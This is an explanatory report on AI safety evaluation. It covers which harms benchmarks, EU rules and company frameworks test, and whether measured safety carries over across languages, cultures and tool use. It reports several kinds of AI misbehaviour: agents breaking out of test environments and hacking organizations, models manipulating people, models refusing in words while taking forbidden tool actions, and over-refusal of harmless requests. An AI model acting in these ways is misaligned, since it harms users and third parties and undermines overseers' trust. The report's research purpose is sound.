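Researchers often test systems on data collected for another purpose. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, traced this habit through machine learning papers from 2015 to 2020, covering 133 tasks such as face recognition and image generation. In more than half of the tasks, researchers used datasets borrowed from other tasks at least 57.8% of the time. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset designed for that task.

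Suitable datasets did exist. For most tasks, researchers had created more datasets of their own than they had borrowed, but they used the borrowed ones more. Familiar datasets are attractive because they let researchers compare their results with earlier ones and show reviewers that they have beaten a recognized record.

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which came from medical research on a Native American community. Machine learning researchers have since used the dataset thousands of times as a practice problem, but taking part in the research did not significantly reduce diabetes in the community.

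Both studies predate today's chatbots. Koch and colleagues also found much less borrowing in language research, where the median rate across tasks was 27.4%, so borrowing may have less influence on chatbot tests. But data availability can affect language benchmarks in other ways, for example in medicine.

*Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) compared medical benchmarks with the work clinicians most wanted AI to take over. Of the 15 most wanted activities that language technology could help with, 11 had no benchmark testing them directly. These included entering patient data, drawing up treatment plans and scheduling appointments. Processing X-rays and other medical images ranked last of the 15 but had nine benchmarks, the most of any activity.

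Blagec and colleagues suggest that privacy is part of the reason, since hospitals can't publish patients' records without first preparing them for release, which takes work and money. By contrast, some of the image benchmarks used pictures from textbooks and published papers. The researchers also suspect that AI developers prioritized tasks that directly affect treatment and neglected paperwork. Because they counted only datasets that other researchers could obtain, they may have missed hospitals' private tests for some of the 11 activities.

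These benchmarks measured usefulness rather than safety, but safety testers face the same obstacle. The most realistic test of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user would draw on real conversations with suicidal users. A company that runs a chatbot has such conversations but can't publish them freely, while a university team usually has to invent them. Ott and colleagues advise designers to start from the most pressing uses of AI instead of whatever data are easy to get, which is good advice but requires funding for the extra work.

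### A small group of authors

Most public benchmarks come from a few countries. Cebrian and colleagues looked up who wrote the benchmarks in a public registry and found that the United States, China and the United Kingdom accounted for 83% of benchmark output. The Gini coefficient by country was 0.889.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally something is divided. Here it equals the average difference in benchmark counts between all pairs of countries, including each country paired with itself, divided by twice the average count per country. If four countries produce 25 benchmarks each, the coefficient is 0. If one produces 97 and the others one each, the average difference is 36 and the average per country is 25, so the coefficient is 36 / 50 = 0.72. With many countries, it approaches 1 as one country's share approaches 100%. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite 0.63 for income in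 South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data.

The figure of 0.889 is somewhat uncertain because Cebrian and colleagues asked a language model to infer where each author worked, and because their rules for including benchmarks favored well-documented projects in English. They also report a coefficient of about 0.89 for institutions' influence, based on citations and engagement from software developers, but their robustness checks start from 0.675. The country figures are extreme enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall picture.

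A Gini coefficient measures how concentrated benchmark authorship is, but not which harms the benchmarks test. Showing that concentration narrows coverage also requires evidence that authors write about what they know. Branford and Kraft describe some evidence of this from an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. A team in Boston could write a test about caste discrimination in India, but it is less likely to think of one or to know which questions to ask.

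Benchmarks from less prominent teams may also attract fewer users. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. About a third of the popular datasets had a dedicated leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. A sample of 40 datasets can't rule out that prominent teams make better ones.

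One advantage of concentrating on the same few benchmarks is that results can be compared. If every developer used a different self-harm test, nobody could tell whose chatbot was safest. This problem already exists for long conversations, which Anthropic and OpenAI score differently. Koch and colleagues add that a benchmark needs sustained attention before researchers can establish whether it measures what it should. Cebrian and colleagues call widely shared benchmarks a form of coordination infrastructure, which becomes more valuable as the number of models grows.

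Safety results are comparable across many developers only if they use the same test. The test's writers can come from three countries or thirty without affecting this, and its items can come from many places. A shared test also allows comparison only on the harms it covers. If every company runs the same toxicity benchmark and none tests advice to minors, customers can compare the companies on toxicity but have no results to compare on advice to minors.

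Simply adding benchmarks may not spread attention more widely. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a steady supply of new benchmarks reduced the concentration of attention much more than discouraging people from reusing old ones. But in their real data, the number of benchmarks grew rapidly after 2021 without a statistically clear fall in concentration.

### Funders and prizes

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces AI benchmarking to the late 1980s, when the US defense research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the projects it paid for were making progress. DARPA had researchers work on the same concrete problems with public data, then scored their systems on data the systems had not seen.

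Later funders had their own interests. Koch and colleagues found that four of the eight leading face recognition datasets were funded only by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government. These four made up about a third of dataset use in that field. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn amid a privacy dispute. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether such funding changes what researchers study.

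Prizes provide more direct evidence, because the organizers state what they want. In March 2024 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, with $250,000 from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. It had four categories:

- robustness, or reliability under attack and in highly unusual situations
- monitoring, which included detecting malicious use
- alignment, or making systems pursue the goals their makers intend
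- safety applications

None of these categories mentions discrimination, privacy, working conditions or environmental damage, although an entry on privacy might have fitted the last one. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the competition had nearly 100 entries and eight winners. At least two of the three top prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to computer security benchmarks. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes one of them, Cybench, which tests how well AI agents can hack. The other was AgentDojo, which Invariant Labs developed with ETH Zurich to test how well agents withstand attacks.

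The judging criteria may have favored harms that are easy to score. According to an unsigned online list, *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, the criteria included "evaluability", appropriate difficulty and working code. These are sensible requirements for a benchmark, but someone studying the working conditions of content moderators would have found them hard to meet.

Companies also run contests on harms that affect their products. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on an Amazon tournament in which some teams attacked AI coding models and others defended them. Each team received cloud computing credits and $250,000 in sponsorship, as much as the whole SafeBench prize fund. Both competitions put a good deal of money into security, though two examples can't show how funders in general divide their money. Security already had a large research community and clear ways to tell whether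 an attack succeeded.

### Inability and unwillingness

Reuel and colleagues divide the gaps in developers' reports into two kinds. They think reliable methods for assessing privacy and working conditions are lacking, so even a willing developer would struggle to report on them. Developers used to publish figures on environmental costs but have largely stopped, which suggests they could still publish them if they wanted to.

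Strong evidence suggests that companies are unwilling, rather than unable, to report their models' environmental impact. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Google and Mistral could evidently produce this information, since both eventually published it for models they had released without it.

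Some harms are also difficult to measure. Another interviewee explained that the effects of using electricity depend on where a data center is, and that some providers of computing power won't disclose even its zip code. That could prevent a precise estimate of carbon emissions, but it can't explain a score of 0, because a developer could earn a 1 just by naming the type of chip it used. A company might be unwilling to name the chip because it wants to hide its costs from competitors, rather than because it wants to avoid embarrassment.

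Gaps in privacy testing seem to be less a result of inability than Reuel and colleagues suggest. Outside testers have published privacy results, and Google's release reports averaged 1.27 out of 3 on privacy, while those from Mistral and several other developers scored 0. The available methods may be imperfect, but outside testers and at least one large developer were able to use them.

Working conditions are only partly hard to measure. Researchers have no standard test for the psychological effects of reading violent material all day. A developer needs no new research to find out what it pays its data workers, or to require its contractors to disclose what they pay, but almost no developer publishes even these figures.

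Bias is harder to classify. One interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it. BBQ and other bias benchmarks do exist, but they may not measure the kinds of bias that matter in a particular product. Meta used to report on bias in detail, so it clearly had some usable method. The reports don't show why it stopped. It may have concluded that the old tests were poor, or decided that publishing the results was no longer worth the effort.

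Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Results from others.** If outsiders with less access can measure a harm, the developer probably can too.
- **The developer's own history.** A company that measured something in 2022 needs a new reason for being unable to measure it now.
- **Responses to incentives.** If results appear soon after a law or a large customer demands them, and no new method has come out in the meantime, unwillingness was the main obstacle. If they appear soon after somebody publishes a better method, inability was.
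- **Internal records.** A list of the tests a company ran, with dates, would show whether it had no result or chose not to publish one.

Internal records would be the most conclusive evidence, but they are the hardest for outsiders to get. They would show whether a company never ran a test because other work seemed more urgent, or ran it and withheld the result because it disliked what it found. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, though the first company needs a reason to test and the second needs a reason to publish. Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for developers that report in good faith, which would help with withheld results but do little about tests that were never run.

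A lack of will can leave researchers and companies unable to test a harm. One interviewee said designing a new evaluation framework is "incredibly time consuming", and a nonprofit developer mentioned a shortage of research staff. Yet the SafeBench competition, with a prize fund of $250,000, attracted nearly 100 benchmarks in 11 months. Some entrants had surely started work before it opened, and security is easier to test than working conditions. Even so, nobody can know how hard a neglected harm is to measure until someone funds a serious attempt.

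## How laws and safety policies choose the harms to test

A law or written safety policy can make a developer test for a harm it would otherwise ignore. The EU has some of the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to what such models can do. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these obligations.

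Signing the Code is voluntary. A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta didn't sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

### Four compulsory risks and an open list

The Code requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks:

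- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples to draw on, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment. Signatories must also consider past incidents, evidence from models already in use and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. At this stage, a company has to think about most of the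 social harms that developers rarely report on, although the examples don't include the working conditions of data workers.

The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Many familiar harms could fail the first condition. Suppose a chatbot ranks job applicants lower if they have foreign-sounding names. This could affect millions of people, but weaker models can do the same, so the developer might argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced ones. Another developer might argue that it is, because only an advanced model is good enough for employers to let it screen applicants unsupervised.

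Under the Code, the company makes this judgment first. It must tell the AI Office how it identifies risks, but the Code doesn't explicitly require the company to explain why it rejected each risk.

### From a named risk to a test

For each risk on its list, a signatory gathers background information, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, estimates its probability and severity, and keeps monitoring after release. For biological weapons, a company might start with a scenario where someone without laboratory training tries to make a virus. It could then define a dangerous level of ability, such as guiding that person past the steps where novices usually fail. Finally, it could run an uplift study, comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only a search engine.

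The Code requires these tests to include open-ended probing for unexpected behavior, and testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. It considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests, and it usually also requires independent outside testers. Before release, the company must send the AI Office all relevant results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the foreseeable conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold.

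The same basic duties apply to any further risk the company identifies. For example, this chapter requires a company to test for mental health risks and report the results only if the company decides that its model poses a systemic risk to mental health. Companies must define measurable levels of danger for the compulsory risks. For other risks, they may use different criteria where such levels don't suit the harm, so they can still include harms that are hard to score.

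Naming a risk in a policy doesn't guarantee that tests will cover it well. The Code's evaluation standards require tests in the relevant forms of input and output, such as text or images, but set no minimum list of languages or user groups. (US law, by contrast, requires many publicly funded clinical trials to include women and minorities.) A company could test for manipulation only in English and only on adults, although the AI Office would have some grounds to object, because the Code requires test results to be a reasonable guide to behavior outside the test.

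The AI Office is also paying for its own tests. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a call for tenders that shares the law's name, has a separate contract for each of the four compulsory risks and a fifth for "sociotechnical risks". For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce scenarios and thresholds, then build new tests that only the Commission can see. They also fit existing public tests into the same scheme.

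The fifth contract could produce evidence on harms that companies leave off their lists. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) describes plans for risk models, tailored evaluations and regular monitoring. The public may not see the results, and because the work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, some of them may arrive long after today's models have gone out of use.

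### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information, request access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or have a model withdrawn. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if the discussions fail.

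The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gave threats to fundamental rights as an example of large-scale harm alongside the four compulsory risks. This suggests that the Commission thinks a company's duty extends beyond those four, but an announcement is weak evidence of what the Commission will enforce.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. Whatever their outcome, the first formal cases would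 not establish what happens to a company that never tests for discrimination, because cyberattacks and loss of control are both on the compulsory list.

Evidence from real use can also add harms to the lists. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and signatories discussed how data on real use could complement pre-release tests. If such data revealed widespread harm to users' mental health, a signatory would have to consider that harm when it next identified risks.

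### What companies put on their own lists

Large developers also have voluntary safety policies, which list dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if a model develops them. The table compares the Code with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| Risk | EU Code | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
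| Chemical and biological weapons | Compulsory | Tracked | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Compulsory | Under research | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Tracked | Included |
| AI that improves itself or automates AI research | Part of loss of control | Tracked | Included |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Compulsory | Outside the framework | Included |
| Discrimination | Example to consider | Not included | Not included |

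Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar emphasis. It has thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but not for discrimination. Anthropic's system cards also assess the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. All three companies may still test for discrimination in their ordinary work, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish many results on harms outside these policies. But a bad result on such a test doesn't trigger the policies' safeguards.

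The biggest disagreement is over persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company narrowed the framework to abilities that meet all five criteria listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible.

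OpenAI announced that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may reduce harm, but none is a test with a threshold that a model must stay below before release. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework for its clearer categories and its attention to new threats, such as models that copy themselves, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns about it.

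If a policy depends on thresholds, it is reasonable to require that a danger be measurable, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But this requirement can also keep a harm off the list indefinitely, because the harm doesn't qualify without a good test, and the company then has less reason to develop one. OpenAI avoids this problem for nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy and three other subjects by making them research categories, for which it is developing tests, but it did not do the same for persuasion.

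Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for models with powerful manipulative abilities. The update drew on outside experts and experience with earlier versions. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. The two companies applied similar principles to similar technology and reached opposite conclusions, so severity alone evidently doesn't determine which harms go on a list.

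The new category soon led to experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) describes studies in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group doesn't use AI, another talks to a model that isn't explicitly told to steer them, and the third talks to a model that is. The researchers then measure changes in attitudes and behavior. They examine both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries. Google DeepMind still calls its threshold exploratory, so researchers have gathered evidence before anyone has settled how much manipulation is too much.

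Google DeepMind's April 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Framework merged misalignment with AI research and added a lower set of "tracked" capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the update an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI must also assess harmful manipulation, even though its own Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California law. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

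*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was also revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest cyber threshold. Both concern cyber risk, which the framework already tracked.

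Government testing bodies also work from lists of harms. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Other UK bodies can still investigate discrimination, but few have comparable technical staff or access to unreleased models.

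### Severe harms or common ones

The people who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, urged the Commission to apply the systemic risk rules only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, explains that they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the AI Office needed many more technical experts and recommended a safety unit of 100 people. An office with too few experts can't examine 20 harms at each company as closely as four.

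Supporters of this approach can also argue that testing before release is most valuable where learning from experience would be disastrous, because some mistakes are irreversible. A developer can retrain a biased chatbot, and courts can compensate some of the victims, but nobody can recall an engineered virus.

*European Democracy Shield*, a policy paper on protecting elections, argues that the European Commission must address invented information, hate speech, bias and discrimination as well as extreme risks. These harms are already happening, and many of the people they affect, such as rejected job applicants, have little influence over developers or regulators. If officials choose which harms to test by severity, these people may have no evidence to support a request to test the harms that affect them.

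The value of a test depends heavily on whether anyone would notice the harm without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team has time for one test. A bias test has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that would harm 1,000 people a week. If users would notice the flaw after four weeks anyway, the test spares 0.5 × 4 × 1,000 = 2,000 people on average. A weapons test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an attack that would harm 10 million people, so it spares 10,000 on average. The team should run the weapons test, especially since an attack would do far more harm to each victim.

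If nobody noticed the bias for two years, however, the bias test would spare 52,000 people. The weapons test would then be better only if the attack harmed each victim more than about five times as much as the bias did, which it might well do. The 1 in 1,000 probability is also a guess. At 1 in 100,000, the weapons test would spare 100 people on average. The case for testing severe harms first is strong when their probability isn't tiny and other people will catch the common harms quickly, but it is much weaker when victims of the common harms can't see what happened to them.

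### Claims that stay within the list

People who disagree about how to divide testing among harms can still agree on what a developer may claim afterwards. A company that spends its whole testing budget on weapons tests may have made a sound choice. Good tests could support a claim that its model provides little help with weapons, but not that the model is safe in general, because they didn't cover other harms.

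Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the reason precise. The odds that a model discriminates, after a good result on weapons tests, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(good weapons result | model discriminates) / P(good weapons result | model doesn't discriminate)

If models that discriminate do as well on weapons tests as fair models do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even ten times as many weapons tests wouldn't change the odds that a model discriminates. A developer that is careful about weapons might also be careful about discrimination, which would push the ratio below 1, but someone would have to show that the two are correlated.

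Some published claims stay within their evidence. For example, Anthropic names the harm when it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Code also uses "safe" in a narrow sense that readers could easily misunderstand. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to a particular systemic risk only if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from negligible differences, and the company has no other reason to expect a material increase in that risk. A model could meet this standard for cyberattacks while giving suicidal teenagers worse advice than its predecessor did. An advertisement that called it "similarly safe or safer" without naming the risk would mislead readers.

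Limiting a safety claim to the harms tested prevents this kind of error, but it doesn't help people exposed to the harms nobody tested. Setting bias aside doesn't make the UK institute's weapons research less sound. But a benefits office that wants to use the same model to assess claimants still needs evidence about discrimination. If the developer says plainly that it has none, the office at least knows to run its own test first.

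## Experiments on whether measured safety carries over to untested cases

A developer that hasn't tested its model for some harm, language or setting may argue that the model will probably behave well there because it behaves well in the cases the developer did test. Researchers can check this argument by testing the same models on both sets of cases. The argument holds up fairly well for some kinds of untested cases and badly for others.

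### The same requests in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on languages. The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts, most harmful, with translations into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most at four settings that control how much a model's answers vary, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving about 1.9 million responses. An AI model graded the responses, and its safe-or-unsafe verdicts on a sample of 300 matched those of two human graders more than 93% of the time.

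A model can fail a Swahili prompt for several reasons. The model may be unsafe in general, the prompt may be one that most models fail, models may handle Swahili badly, or that one prompt may cause trouble only in Swahili. A failure rate mixes these causes together. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to tell a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In simplified form, their model is:

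P(safe answer) = σ(robustness − prompt difficulty − language difficulty − gap)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. The four terms are:

- **Robustness:** how safe a configuration is in general.
- **Prompt difficulty:** how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- **Language difficulty:** an amount that applies to every prompt in a language.
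- **Gap:** whatever remains for one prompt in one language. The method pulls each gap toward zero unless the data clearly support a larger one.

The full version also lets a configuration's safety vary by language and gives more weight to prompts that separate safe configurations from unsafe ones.

Suppose a configuration has a robustness of 2 and a prompt has a difficulty of 0.5. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language with a difficulty of 0.3, the chance falls to 77%. If the prompt also has a gap of 2 in that language, the chance falls to 31%. A developer that knew only the average for the language would expect about 77%.

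### A shared tendency to refuse

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether each configuration needed only one robustness score or a separate score for each type of harm. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why the same configurations do well on many prompts. The strongest factor was 7.37 times as strong as the next, well above the ratio of 3 they required. Configurations that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others, which supports the idea that safety carries over between types of harm.

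Support was weaker on a second prompt set, XSafety, where the ratio was only 3.31. The 61 configurations are also less independent than they look, because different settings of the same model had almost the same robustness.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, and they cite research on models' internal workings that supports this. But developers' habits could produce the same pattern. A company that trains its model carefully to refuse requests about weapons probably does the same for fraud and child abuse. MultiJail's 18 categories are all familiar harms, so the pattern is weak evidence of how models respond to a harm that no developer thought to train against.

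The shared tendency also seems to be about refusal in particular, not safety as a whole. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134 models' results on eight benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fit the data poorly. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01). Models that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful.

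The third factor is less certain. It rests on two benchmarks, the only two of the eight that used simple text matching to score answers, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

Scoring could also make harms look more closely related than they are. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how their five benchmarks ranked models on each type of harm. The benchmarks largely agreed on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but much less on privacy, where it was 0.29. A benchmark's privacy ranking correlated much more strongly with its own rankings for other harms (0.69) than with other benchmarks' privacy rankings. Zhang and colleagues used one grader for everything, so some of the shared factor they found may come from the grader.

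The evidence for a shared factor is even weaker for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 18 models' scores on agent-safety benchmarks and general knowledge tests. One pattern accounted for 48.7% of the variation, but when the analysis used ranks instead of scores, a standard check found no factor worth keeping. Eighteen models may be too few to detect a shared factor.

### Where languages break the pattern

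Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, although earlier research had found that models are less safe in languages with little digital text. A developer therefore cannot assume that its English result is the best case. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five Claude ones. Counting each model once, the share was 6 of 16. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

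Zhang and colleagues tested whether incomprehension explained Grok's better results in Bengali, since a model can't help with a harmful request it doesn't understand. Only about 2% of Grok's answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali showed signs of incomprehension, and correcting for them barely changed the results.

On XSafety, the number of configurations that did worst in English was again 22, this time out of 53. However, eight of the Grok configurations were no longer among them, and eight OpenAI configurations now were. Doing worst in English is therefore common, but results on one set of prompts don't reliably predict which models will do so on another.

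The gaps for individual prompts are even harder to predict. Large gaps were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination, but language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation. Some gaps came from faults in the test. The five largest all came from one prompt about hot-wiring a car, whose Bengali version asked how to warm up a car. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asked for an American's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

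Zhang and colleagues then tested carry-over directly. They left out one language at a time, fitted their model to the other nine, and predicted which answers in the missing language would be safe. The predictions had an average AUC (area under the curve) of 0.875, with scores for individual languages ranging from 0.765 to 0.910. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. Predictions based only on each configuration's average safety scored 0.701, so knowing which prompts cause trouble in other languages helps considerably.

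When Zhang and colleagues left out one language entirely, the score was 0.875 whether or not the model included the gaps, because nobody can estimate a language's gaps without data from that language. When they instead left out random answers from all ten languages, including the gaps raised the score from 0.887 to 0.939. Data from nine languages can therefore help predict results in the tenth, but not which prompts are unusually dangerous in it.

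AUC also measures only whether predictions are in the right order. If two prompts fail 10% and 30% of the time, predictions of 1% and 3% would score as well as the correct rates. A developer's predictions could therefore have an excellent AUC for Swahili and still badly underestimate how often its model fails in that language.

### Local harms and cultural sensitivity

Translated prompts can miss harms that depend on local customs or institutions. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests for ten countries, each written in one of the country's main languages. Some prompts ask for help with harmful acts, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposits that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. Others are ordinary requests that contain a cultural mistake. In one, a user in Türkiye plans to throw away bread, not knowing that people there consider this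 disrespectful. The model passes if it points out the mistake.

The table shows six of the ten leading models tested.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Cultural problems noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

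Choi and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that had already worked on another model, so their rates of unsafe answers are much higher than ordinary users would see.

Across all ten models, the correlation between unsafe answers and cultural problems noticed was −0.74, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. But this result was largely due to three open-weight models. Among the other seven, the correlation was only −0.27, which could easily be due to chance. Seven models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most cultural problems of all ten and still gave unsafe answers to 43.4% of harmful requests.

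Results also varied greatly by country. Grok 4.20 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the American prompts and 48.2% of the Spanish ones. Choi and colleagues can't separate the effect of country from that of language, but a developer that tested only the American prompts would have missed the higher rate of unsafe answers on the Spanish ones.

Even knowledge of a custom didn't carry over well from one type of question to another. When users brought up the sensitive act directly, the ten models recognized the problem 83.2% of the time on average. Every model did worse when the act was a small detail in a larger task, and the average fell to 49.9%.

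Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Some gave few unsafe answers because they rarely answered sensibly at all, which the researchers call "comprehension-masked safety". Of the seven models with unsafe rates below 35%, four gave irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than proper refusals. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, had an unsafe rate of 8.0% but scored close to chance on a test of general knowledge.

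Across these 27 models, the correlation between unsafe and irrelevant replies was −0.81. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that gives irrelevant replies to 70% of prompts can't give unsafe replies to more than 30%. But the distinction between safe and irrelevant replies matters to anyone who plans to improve such a model, because better French would make CroissantLLM more useful but could also make it more dangerous.

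### From chat to action

Testing models as agents is a stricter check on whether safety carries over, because a model that refuses a request in words may still act on it. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests in ordinary chat and with access to simulated tools for finance, healthcare, education and legal work. Software checked whether the model tried any of 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected patient data. The last column covers only the harmful requests that the model refused in chat.

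| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool use after a refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |

Llama and Qwen looked equally safe in chat. When given tools, Qwen took a forbidden action on requests it had refused in chat more than twice as often as Llama did. A buyer comparing only the chat scores would have seen no safety reason to prefer Llama.

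The tools may not account for all of this difference. Gupta and colleagues changed the wording to suit each setting and, in the tool versions, asked for particular tools by name. Models are also inconsistent, so one that refused a request in chat might have agreed to it on a second try.

Command R's low figure is misleading for much the same reason as CroissantLLM's. It used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every time it did, the action was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a similar pattern in six more advanced models. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden actions in 80% of tests, while the other five did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its tests. In tests where a model used at least one tool, all six avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time. Models sometimes refused in words while attempting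 the forbidden action, and 219 such cases remained even when the instructions stressed safety.

Gupta and colleagues also measured an internal signal associated with refusal in their five models. The signal was weaker in four of them when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe actions in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe actions, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A shared refusal mechanism may therefore exist but not work reliably outside chat.

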